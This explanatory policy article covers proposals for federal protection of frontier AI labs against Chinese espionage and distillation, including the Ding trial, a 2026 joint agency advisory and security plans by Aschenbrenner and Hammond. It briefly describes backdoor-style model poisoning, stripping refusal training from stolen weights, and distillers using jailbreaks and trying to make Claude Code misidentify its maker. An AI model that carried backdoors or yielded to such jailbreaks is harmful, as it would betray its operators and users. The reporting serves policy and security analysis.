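# Tech-right calls for federal help in protecting frontier AI labs from Chinese espionage

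## What could a spy take from an AI lab, and who wants Washington to help stop it?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A group of American writers wants the government to regulate these private businesses lightly but also to help protect them from Chinese spies. Many of these writers work at or near the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology think tank in Washington. They belong to the tech right, a loose collection of technologists, investors and policy writers who combine support for fast technological progress with conservative politics. Their requests range from classified warnings about hackers to federal security rules for every large lab. How sensible each request seems depends largely on what a spy would try to steal.

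### Weights, methods and copied abilities

A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. The file may take up terabytes, but anyone with unrestricted access to it could easily copy it, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).

Someone who stole a copy of a model's weights would have its full abilities without paying for the training, and could immediately turn them to military work, surveillance or hacking, Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026). Labs also train their models to refuse certain requests, but much of that training resides in the weights, so a thief could strip it out and pass on an unrestricted version, according to the research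 agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026). As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

A thief with the weights would still need data centers full of chips to run the model for an army or a ministry, because one copy serves only a few users. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organizations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. The stolen model would also fall behind as the lab trained better ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the labs better protected, conceded in 2024 that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would do little for China without the methods used to train it. He did so in Situational Awareness, an essay series that much of the later debate draws on. He worried about the later theft of a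 model that can do the work of AI researchers, because the thief could start using it to improve itself.

The second thing a spy could take is algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how for building better models, such as how to design the network, prepare the data and run the training. Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 each year. Two years of secrets would then be worth ten times as many chips, and four years a hundred times as many. By comparison, he guessed that American export controls on chips raise computing costs for Chinese labs perhaps threefold. This calculation depends on his assumption that American labs would be years ahead in methods if nothing leaked, which outsiders have no good way to check.

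Insights are harder to use than weights. The thief needs engineers who can make the method work, as Mahmood notes, and a more efficient method only multiplies the computing power the thief already has. But a person can carry an insight out of the building in their head. Mahmood thinks such secrets are difficult to protect because a lab's engineers, researchers and support staff all need access to some of them. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful, estimating that only dozens of people at a lab need the working details of any one breakthrough. He points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an hour's indiscreet conversation could wipe out a firm's advantage. Much of the case for vetting staff depends on which of them is right about how many people need access.

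Copying by distillation requires no spy inside the lab at all. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A company that wants to copy an American model against the owner's wishes opens large numbers of accounts, often fraudulent ones, sends the model a mass of questions, and uses the answers as training data. AI Frontiers describes this as a partial reconstruction of the original's weights, which is loose: the copy ends up with different numbers that produce some of the same behavior. (Researchers have separately managed to extract pieces of an OpenAI model's actual weights by querying it.)

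The distiller saves much of the cost of invention, but misses any ability that the questions did not draw out and any model that the lab keeps to itself, and has to copy each new version afresh. Mahmood argues that this explains why Chinese models have trailed American ones by a fairly steady seven months. It might, but capable competitors with fewer chips would also be likely to lag steadily, and Mahmood concedes that nobody can easily say how much distillation speeds China up. Distillation is also a less clear-cut offense than theft. It breaks the labs' terms of service, yet the labs allow some customers to do it, so a defender has to tell permitted use from hostile use by looking at patterns of accounts and queries, and background checks on employees would not help.

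Someone with enough access to steal a model could corrupt it instead. Most of the writers discussed here concentrate on theft, but Mahmood devotes several pages to "model poisoning", in which an attacker adds doctored text to the training data so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a particular cue.

### Who catches spies

Counterintelligence is government work to find, block and prosecute foreign spying. It includes following foreign intelligence officers, warning the people they target and vetting those who handle secrets. It overlaps with cybersecurity, but a company's security team mostly wants the intruder out, while a counterintelligence officer also wants to know who sent the intruder, whom else they have approached and whether a prosecution is possible. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, David Feith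 argued that the system developed during the Cold War, when most sensitive technology sat in government laboratories, on military bases or with a limited set of defense contractors. Now much of it sits in commercial firms whose staff travel, publish and change jobs. Feith says that a company crosses a "counterintelligence threshold" when its technology becomes valuable enough for a foreign intelligence service to target, and that Washington has no systematic way of noticing when this happens.

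Several agencies share the job. According to David DiMolfetta (2026) of Defense One, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, leads much of the domestic work. It can investigate and arrest people inside the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks and helps defend American ones, so it knows firsthand how state attackers behave. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, advises civilian agencies and private companies on defending their networks but does not make arrests. The Defense Department's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vets people and firms that handle classified work, so it does not cover a lab without a classified contract.

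The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is supposed to coordinate these parts. It houses the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which shares intelligence with foreign partners to better understand espionage campaigns, according to ExecutiveGov. In September 2025 officials were considering cuts to the center, according to Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025). In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Since October 2026 the director, Jay Clayton, has also run AI policy for the White House, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026), so he now oversees both the center and the administration's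 dealings with the industry it might protect.

### The Foundation for American Innovation

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and later became the Lincoln Network. It aimed to bridge the gap between Silicon Valley and Washington "from a pro-market, pro-innovation perspective", according to Lincoln Network's *Lincoln's 2018 funding breakdown and commitment to independence* (2019). It took its present name in 2023 and now has its headquarters near the Capitol. Its revenue grew from about $5 million in 2024 to around $20 million in 2025, according to preliminary figures in *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026). FAI generally takes no positions of its own and lets its staff disagree in public, according to its *About* page, so a position attributed to FAI is nearly always one that one or two of its fellows have signed.

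Three of them matter most here. Samuel Hammond directs AI policy and is the chief economist. He previously worked as an economist for the Canadian government and at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank. In an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, Hammond described himself as a former "hardcore libertarian" who came to believe that strong states partly create property rights and the rule of law. His first recommendation on AI is to do whatever it takes to keep the American and Western lead. But he opposes a secret federal project to build advanced AI because he thinks it would be dangerous and slower than leaving the work to the companies.

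Dean Ball has been closest to power. He was a senior policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from April to August 2025. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to him, says in its profile *Dean Ball* that he was the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan during that time. FAI's leaders call him a co-author. He then became a senior fellow at FAI, and on July 6, 2026 he started at OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures, while remaining a nonresident senior fellow at FAI. His team at OpenAI works on catastrophic risk, the company's internal governance, and relations between the labs and governments, especially the federal government. When he announced the move in *That Untravell'd World*, Ball said that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter, though he expected limits on what he could say about lawsuits and confidential plans.

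Daniel King, a research fellow at FAI, came to AI policy from a power-generation startup and works mostly on data centers and the electricity they need. His colleague Geneva Kirk Drayson writes in *Updates from the AI Team* that he also gave technical help on the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted unanimously to advance.

Some of the companies that federal protection would benefit have funded the people recommending it. FAI's list of past corporate supporters and event sponsors includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the venture firm a16z. Industry and venture capital supplied 31 percent of FAI's money in 2025, and philanthropic foundations supplied 56 percent. Its philanthropic supporters include Coefficient Giving, which under its former name, Open Philanthropy, recommended a $552,500 grant to FAI for policy work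 on AI safety. Donors of that sort tend to favor more oversight of the labs than the labs' investors do, but both have reasons to want the weights kept safe. The funding is therefore a better guide to the form of help a writer might prefer than to whether the writer wants the weights protected. Free, unconditional federal assistance would suit the corporate sponsors well, but compulsory standards would not, so a writer who asks for such standards is arguing against the sponsors' convenience.

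FAI also has personal ties to the government. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office where Ball worked, is a former FAI board member, and Alexei Bulazel, senior director for cyber at the National Security Council, was a nonresident fellow there. The Revolving Door Project presents such links as evidence of industry capture. Because of these links, FAI's writers may also know better than most outsiders what the agencies can do.

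### The allies

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), where Mahmood directs AI policy, is closer to the president than FAI is. Trump allies Linda McMahon, Brooke Rollins and Larry Kudlow founded it, and Ball once held a fellowship there. AFPI is also more willing than FAI to impose security requirements on labs. Mahmood suggested that Congress let the Pentagon set minimum standards for all large American AI developers, including those that don't sell to it.

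Jack Crovitz works at Palantir, which sells software to defense and intelligence agencies, and is executive editor of *The Republic*, the Palantir Foundation's journal. In a December 2025 op-ed, which The Greek Courier (2025) reposted, he called for labs to report security incidents, on the model of an existing rule for defense contractors. Palantir would have a commercial interest in a larger federal security effort. The group of advocates is small, and Crovitz also wrote, with two others, the March 2026 AFPI study that Mahmood's testimony draws on.

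Feith is a China specialist from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank known for its hawkish foreign policy. The labs are one of five areas he wants guarded, along with military bases, the power grid, the chip supply chain and promising startups. He would start with voluntary help and later add stronger obligations for companies that receive classified information or sensitive contracts. He is also the most comfortable of the group with government, and says the state should build whatever capacity it lacks for national security.

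Aschenbrenner belongs to no conservative institution. His essays came out in June 2024, before most of this literature, and Mahmood cites them as an example of foresight that the government lacked. He goes further than any of the others. He thinks that security good enough to stop a determined Chinese effort "will only be possible with government help", and repeats an expert's view that it would take something close to a government project, which Hammond warns against. He turned the essays into the thesis for a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, the fund nearly collapsed in July 2026 and survived with about $10 billion, including a large stake in Anthropic. The couple in the headline are Aschenbrenner and Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. He made his argument before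 he started the fund, so the investment cannot have prompted it, but he now stands to gain if taxpayers make Anthropic's assets safer.

These writers want federal officials kept out of most decisions about how a model is built, yet they would invite them to decide who may build it. The Action Plan that Ball drafted calls for federal deregulation and pushes back against state AI laws. Ball also fought SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made large developers test their models for safety and answer for the harms they caused. Guarding a lab against a foreign intelligence service is more intrusive than most of what that bill proposed. It can mean investigators looking into an engineer's finances and family, and NSA staff probing a company's network for weak points. Ball saw one difficulty early, telling AI Frontiers in 2025 that top engineers would go and work for a startup if they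 were told to move to an isolated government site in rural North Dakota.

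## What have Chinese actors been shown to take?

There is no public proof that China has stolen the weights of a frontier model. A San Francisco jury found that a Google engineer who was starting a company in China had copied documents about Google's supercomputers. Three American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities by sending them large numbers of queries. The claim that foreign spies are already inside every lab is based on inference.

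### The engineer at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Around June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023, while still employed by Google, he was founding his own company in China and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could reproduce Google's supercomputing technology with some changes. In December 2023, shortly before he quit Google, he moved the files from the cloud account to his personal computer.

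The files described the hardware and software used to train and run large models: Google's custom chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, and a network card that speeds up traffic between them. The department's list includes no model weights. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, classed much of what was taken as hardware secrets. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She pointed out that chip designs are of limited use to a thief without access to a leading-edge chip plant, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of those. Software for managing a large cluster doesn't require such a plant, so it may have been more useful, although Google presumably wrote much of it for its own chips.

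In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would do so. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he said he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. They also argued that he meant to help two Chinese government-controlled entities. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

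On August 20 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts but let the theft counts stand. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Ding applied to the talent plan in late 2023, months after the uploading ended, which may be one reason the application was not enough to sustain the espionage counts. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

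Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction.

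The State Department has gone further than the court. In October it sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, along with the startup incubator MiraclePlus, which had given the company seed money, and three entities linked to the incubator. The department said that Zhisuan "has knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department did not have to prove this to a jury, and its wording leaves open whether anyone in China has built anything with Google's files. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

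The case is good evidence that one trusted employee can take valuable documents out of a company for about a year. It does little to show a Chinese intelligence operation, because the government had every reason to prove a link to Beijing and, in the judge's view, failed. It gives some support to those who want the labs to check staff for foreign ties, since such checks should catch a man running a Chinese company while working at Google.

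### The distillation campaigns

The U.S. government has published far more about distillation than about espionage. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies targeted versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies wrote that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop.

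The agencies described several methods. Chinese users buy access through "transfer stations", gray-market resellers that offer American models at a fraction of the official price and hide the user's identity. StepFun pooled its employees' subscriptions and spread the traffic across them. DeepSeek prompted models to write out their reasoning step by step. Providers try to prevent this because a model trained on the reasoning can learn the method as well as the answer. MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. It also tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. These details probably come from the providers' own logs, and they make the basic accusation hard to dismiss.

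The agencies' claim that DeepSeek's campaign helped train V3 and R1, the models that made the company famous, is weaker. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the American models on the agencies' list of its targets existed. GPT-5, for example, came out in August 2025. Only the GPT-4 variants on the list could have contributed to the original V3 and R1, and a campaign that began in late 2024 would have had little time to collect data from them. The newer models could have helped only with later versions.

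The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had said the figure covered only the final training run, and the agencies offered no accounting of their own.

The agencies judged that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which SecureWorld notes is an inference without direct evidence of state direction. The government could have known what the companies were doing without having asked for it. In April, Toner had urged the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out whether the Chinese companies were coordinating their distillation, with or without official help. Five months later, the agencies publicly claimed nothing stronger about the government's role than likely awareness.

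Much of the supporting evidence comes from the American companies. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google cited one attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The companies decided for themselves which traffic counted as an attack, and all three gain if Washington acts against Chinese rivals. But companies don't like telling customers that they missed thousands of fake accounts for months, and the three compete fiercely with one another.

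On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent agency heads a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, he wrote that the campaigns relied on "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. The number resembles Anthropic's, so the memo may have rested partly on what the companies had told the government and should not count as fully independent confirmation. The accusation could have complicated President Trump's coming visit to Beijing, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), which suggests that the White House did not make it lightly. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according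 to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

### Are spies already inside the labs?

Gladstone AI, a consultancy that the State Department once hired to study the dangers of advanced AI, has estimated that all the frontier labs are almost certainly penetrated. How plausible this is depends on what "penetrated" means.

It is easy to believe that a foreign service has a source somewhere on the labs' staff, or has at some point read an employee's messages. In his 2026 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Andrew Lohn listed earlier Chinese operations that took intellectual property from American technology giants in 2009, and later the federal government's personnel records and credit data on about half of all Americans. Lohn, who works on cybersecurity at CSET, described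 the AI companies as often "relative upstarts" with little experience of sophisticated espionage. Toner cited a 2024 RAND analysis that found many ways the labs could improve their security immediately.

In 2023 an attacker entered OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. The *New York Times*, which broke the story the following year, reported that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. In the spring of 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. Toner told the senators about both breaches and did not attribute either to China. The breaches still support Gladstone's case, because if a lone hacker could read OpenAI's internal discussions, a Chinese intelligence service presumably could too.

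A spy case at OpenAI that became public in October 2026 appears to involve Saudi Arabia, not China. If so, it strengthens the view that foreign governments see the labs' staff as targets, but it isn't evidence of what China has taken.

There is little evidence that the labs are "penetrated" in the sense that Chinese intelligence can take whatever it likes, including model weights. Some evidence points the other way, since Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to extract capabilities by asking models millions of questions, when stolen weights would have given them those capabilities in full. But an intelligence service might hold a stolen model and keep it from Chinese companies because their products could reveal the theft.

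Toner gave the Senate a list of stolen AI secrets in April 2026. It contained no model weights, and neither the Ding prosecution nor the September advisory concerned any. This is only modestly reassuring, because a theft could go undetected or unreported. A careful thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, the public learned of the OpenAI breach from a newspaper a year after it happened, and state laws on reporting such incidents impose requirements that Lohn calls generic.

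Past restraint may also be a poor guide to the future. Lohn argued that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, when leading models began to offer a real advantage in hacking. At the time, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from general use, so the Chinese government would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. The labs also knew of thousands of newly found, unfixed software flaws, which a foreign hacking unit might want even more than the model that found them.

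Lohn thinks Beijing still has mixed incentives, however. It blocks American AI services, and it has discouraged its companies from buying American chips even when Washington allowed the sale. It fears depending on technology that the United States could cut off or that its makers could have tampered with.

### How much of China's progress does copying explain?

Mahmood and his colleagues at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) take the steady lag of Chinese models, about seven months by their count, as a sign of distillation. Lohn also puts the lag at about half a year but disagrees about its cause.

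Toner told the Senate that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation and that it clearly gave Chinese developers a boost. But she thought it unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason they could follow American companies so quickly. Distillation mostly provides training data, which lets a developer shorten or skip some phases of the work, but the developer still has to design a network, gather the rest of the data, find the chips and run the training. She added that Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative, and that a policy assuming they only steal would be mistaken.

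Lohn took no position on how much of China's progress comes from theft. He and Toner work at the same center, so their testimony is closer to one institution's view than to two independent ones.

The September advisory is compatible with Toner's estimate, even though the agencies put distillation at the core of the six companies' strategy. The agencies described how much effort the companies put into distillation, while Toner was estimating how much of the result it accounts for. A company could build its whole data operation around American models and still owe most of its progress to its engineers and chips. But the advisory shows broader copying than the February disclosures suggested, since it covers six companies instead of three, and this should raise estimates of distillation's share. Nobody has published a measurement of that share.

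The lag itself is weak evidence, because several things could explain it. Distillation would produce a steady lag, since someone who copies cannot overtake the original, but so would any other channel through which American advances reach China after a delay. Toner noted that a valuable algorithmic secret may be only a sentence or two long, and that researchers who change jobs often carry such secrets between companies and countries. Lohn described Chinese recruitment programs that attract AI researchers to China and pressure that coerces others to return, and he faulted American policies that drove foreign talent away. He also said that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in one smuggling investigation, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft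 convictions stand*, though the detention does not establish guilt.

One detail in the advisory counts against the AFPI reading. If MiniMax could redirect its queries to a new Claude model within a day, the rest of Chinese companies' half-year lag must come from something other than access to outputs, such as a shortage of chips, the time a training run takes, or work that distillation can't replace. Tighter account controls would still slow the copiers, but perhaps by less than Mahmood's argument implies.

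Abilities that the labs restrict offer a better test. Anthropic withheld Mythos from ordinary customers because of its skill at hacking, so distillers could not easily copy it. If Chinese models matched that skill as quickly as they usually catch up, distillation would be a very unlikely explanation, and investigators would have to consider theft, independent work or both. If Chinese models fell much further behind in hacking than in ordinary programming, the AFPI account would look much stronger.

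Distillation can do damage even if it explains little of the lag. In Lohn's view, American companies are racing to build the most capable system whatever it costs, while Chinese companies are competing for wide use by giving away models that are cheap to develop and good enough for many tasks. Even large American companies use these models, partly because they can run them on their own servers. A company that copies with that aim only needs to stay close enough to take customers from the companies that paid for the research, and distillation suits that purpose well.

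### Why distillers and spies call for different tools

A lab can guard against spies by giving fewer people access to its secrets, monitoring those who have access, and keeping model weights on isolated machines. Even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent distillation, because distillation uses the answers that the lab sells to the public. Blocking every fraudulent account would make distillation harder, but it would not have stopped Linwei Ding.

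Hostile customers are hard to pick out one account at a time. Anthropic's February figures work out to roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach, so the campaign becomes visible only when someone connects the accounts. The September advisory therefore told companies to look for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, shared registration and payment details, and groups of accounts that act in step. The agencies also recommended giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, because a warned distiller would move to other accounts. Anthropic had apparently tried something harsher. Lohn mentions that code that leaked from the company in the spring contained a routine meant to poison models that tried to copy its product.

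These defenses can hurt innocent people. A large business customer or an outside tester may look much like a distiller, and now that the agencies have published their advice, any heavy user has reason to wonder whether a company is secretly giving them worse answers. Toner warned that many ways of clamping down would flag legitimate activity and make the products harder to use, a real disadvantage for companies competing with free Chinese models. Vetting also hurts innocent people, especially foreign-born researchers, but it affects a few thousand employees rather than millions of customers.

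No lab sees a whole campaign, because the same resellers sell access to several companies' models. The labs share some information under a 2015 cybersecurity law, but Toner says their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing for fear of antitrust suits. She asked the Justice Department to say clearly that the labs may cooperate, which would cost the government almost nothing and would not require a federal officer inside a lab.

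The law also covers theft by spies more clearly than it covers distillation. Ding's theft was a crime whether or not he worked for Beijing. Lohn told the commission that it is uncertain whether distillation violates the federal law against computer hacking, the main digital copyright law or the economic espionage statute. The labs could sue over their terms of service, but that may not deter a company in Hangzhou. Toner noted that a distiller who recreates a competitor's training data might be guilty of acquiring trade secrets by improper means, though courts would have to accept the theory. Chhabria's ruling makes an economic espionage charge look harder still, because prosecutors would have to show what the distillers intended for the Chinese government, and the September advisory covers only what that government probably knew. Lohn thought the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which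 the Senate took up in April, might help by making distillation explicitly illicit, but doubted that it was strong enough to deter the practice.

Some defenses work against both threats. An NSA warning about a Chinese hacking group may help a lab spot both intruders and fake customers, and a team that monitors for misuse can look for both distillation and hackers using the model to plan attacks. Toner would put federal effort into these defenses. She worried that devoting money and analysts to distillation alone would take them away from the search for Chinese hackers using American models.

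## What do tech-right writers ask the government to do?

Tech-right writers who want federal protection for the labs differ widely over what form it should take. In 2024 Aschenbrenner asked for security close to that of a military base. Hammond, at FAI, has mainly asked that the government know what the labs are building. Writers at AFPI, Palantir and the Hudson Institute fall between these two and have made most of the detailed requests for help against spies.

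### Aschenbrenner's list

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner divided lab security into two stages. He thought the labs could fend off ordinary commercial espionage themselves if they copied the practices of secretive hedge funds, or guarded their research as carefully as Google guards its customers' data. He wrote that they had refused to do even this whenever it required any sacrifice. In the second stage, China's intelligence services would make AI their top priority and spend billions of dollars on stealing it, and he did not believe private companies could withstand that. He argued that only the state can make employees submit to intense vetting, threaten them with prison for leaking, and draw on what the NSA knows about how governments break into networks.

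For the second stage, he calls for data centers with no connection to outside networks, protected by fortifications, cleared staff and an on-site response team. Researchers would work in SCIFs, secure rooms built for handling the most sensitive intelligence. They would need security clearances and would have to accept integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave their jobs. Each would know only their own part of the work. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the lab could use very little outside software. The NSA or a similar body would keep attacking the lab's defenses to find the gaps before China did.

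Aschenbrenner applied the same rules to the machines that run finished models for users, because they also hold the weights and he expected them to outnumber the machines used for training. This is the hardest item to reconcile with running a business, because a company cannot sell a chatbot from computers that are cut off from the internet. The rule could therefore cover only models that a lab did not sell. He was thinking mostly of future models that could do the work of AI researchers, which a lab might well keep to itself.

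He admitted that he had never worked in government security and could not say exactly what would be needed. For details, he referred readers to a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research organization with long ties to the Pentagon. His list is better read as an illustration of the effort's scale than as a specification.

He wanted work on secure data centers to begin in 2024 because they take years to design and build. He also predicted that, unless something changed, the labs would leak the key breakthroughs behind human-level AI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and no public record shows that such a leak happened. But the prediction is hard to check, because a researcher can pass on a breakthrough in conversation without leaving a trace.

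Aschenbrenner supported his argument by quoting Marc Andreessen, a prominent figure of the tech right and co-founder of the venture firm a16z. Andreessen had written that bribed cleaners could plant devices in the labs' laptops, and that he assumed China was already getting nightly downloads of all American AI research. He gave no evidence for that assumption.

Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" is the closest these writers have to a common source, though some draw on it much more than others. Mahmood quotes Aschenbrenner's complaint that the labs did almost no background checking. Hammond called one of his proposals a "Situational Awareness" room, which may refer to the essay or just use the ordinary military phrase. Crovitz and Feith do not name Aschenbrenner when they make their requests. None of these writers has adopted all of his requests.

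### Hammond: make the labs tell the government more

Early in 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. Hammond replied in March with a comment that the Foundation for American Innovation published. Nearly everything he requested in the section "Frontier AI security and visibility" concerns visibility.

Hammond asked for a 24-hour AI Operations Center to follow the most advanced models and assess their risks as they appeared. A senior member of the National Security Council's staff would coordinate it with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. To keep the center informed, Hammond wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Section 705 of the act lets officials demand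 information from companies and makes willful refusal an offense.

Hammond also wanted to bring back a modified version of a section of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump had revoked in January. The section had required companies to tell the government if they were developing, or intended to develop, powerful models with possible military uses. Biden's order identified such models by the amount of computation used to train them, but Hammond would identify them by what they could do and cover only those that significantly advanced the state of the art. Federal testers and the national laboratories would work with industry to measure these capabilities, starting with whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

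This would exempt companies that use a lot of computing power without advancing the state of the art. But before training, a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use and can only guess what the model will be able to do, so a requirement to report planned models would depend on that guess.

The original section also required companies to describe how they protected their weights. Hammond did not say whether his version would keep that requirement. If it did, officials would learn how well each lab guarded its models, a useful first step against theft.

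Two of Hammond's other requests relate less directly to security. He wanted the federal office that tests AI models to check American open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, for hidden backdoors and contaminated training data. These checks could catch the kind of poisoning that worries Mahmood, but Hammond proposed them to make the models easier to sell abroad. The office, a small unit of the Commerce Department, was then called the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

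In the part of the comment about energy, he asked the president to use emergency powers to speed up construction of secure AI data centers for the Defense Department. These would protect the military's own use of AI, but they would protect a company's weights only if the company stored them there.

Hammond did not ask for background checks on lab staff, security clearances, warnings about foreign hackers or federal help after a break-in. This is a little surprising, because he gave competition with China as a main reason for his plan. In the part of his comment on chip smuggling to China, he did ask for closer cooperation between the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the chip controls. He also proposed rewards for people who report smuggling.

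Hammond's requests could still help to protect the labs. Officials who know which company is about to produce an unusually capable model can warn that company first. But the Operations Center would also become a target, because it would hold current information about every leading American lab. Aschenbrenner pointed out that hackers have already stolen 22 million security clearance files from the federal government. Hammond did not discuss how the center would protect what it collected.

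Four months later the administration published its plan, and Hammond responded the next day in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025). He wrote that his main recommendation had long been basic monitoring and oversight of the top labs, as a precondition for securing advanced AI. He thought the labs had so far been good about reporting incidents voluntarily, but that leaving out or delaying relevant information "shouldn't even be an option." He welcomed a new information-sharing center under the Department of Homeland Security, which he expected to lead to prompt incident reports. The plan did not include the compulsory powers he had asked for in March.

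Hammond praised several of the plan's measures on frontier AI, such as testing models for national security risks and making it harder to produce dangerous pathogens. He did not mention the measure closest to counterintelligence, an instruction to CAISI to work with AI developers against foreign and insider threats, which appears in a table of the center's tasks in the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Hammond may have had limited space, but the omission fits the March comment, in which he worried much more that AI developments might surprise the government than that China might steal them.

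### Ball and King: little on spies

FAI's writers have published few later texts on espionage against the labs. Ball's clearest contribution is the Action Plan, including its line about foreign and insider threats, but many people shape a government document, so it is weak evidence of what one drafter wants. In mid-2026 Drayson described the FAI team's work on robotics, nuclear deterrence, surveillance and data centers, but listed no paper on spying at AI companies. The team was then looking for a senior fellow to cover cybersecurity and AI, so it may publish more on the subject.

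In June 2026, King came closest to asking for federal help in protecting the labs. But his post, the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026), is mainly about giving federal cyber defenders early access to new models so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers find them. President Trump had just signed an order creating a voluntary scheme of this sort, with up to 30 days of early access, down from 90 in an earlier draft. King wanted a permanent arrangement that kept pace with the labs' releases.

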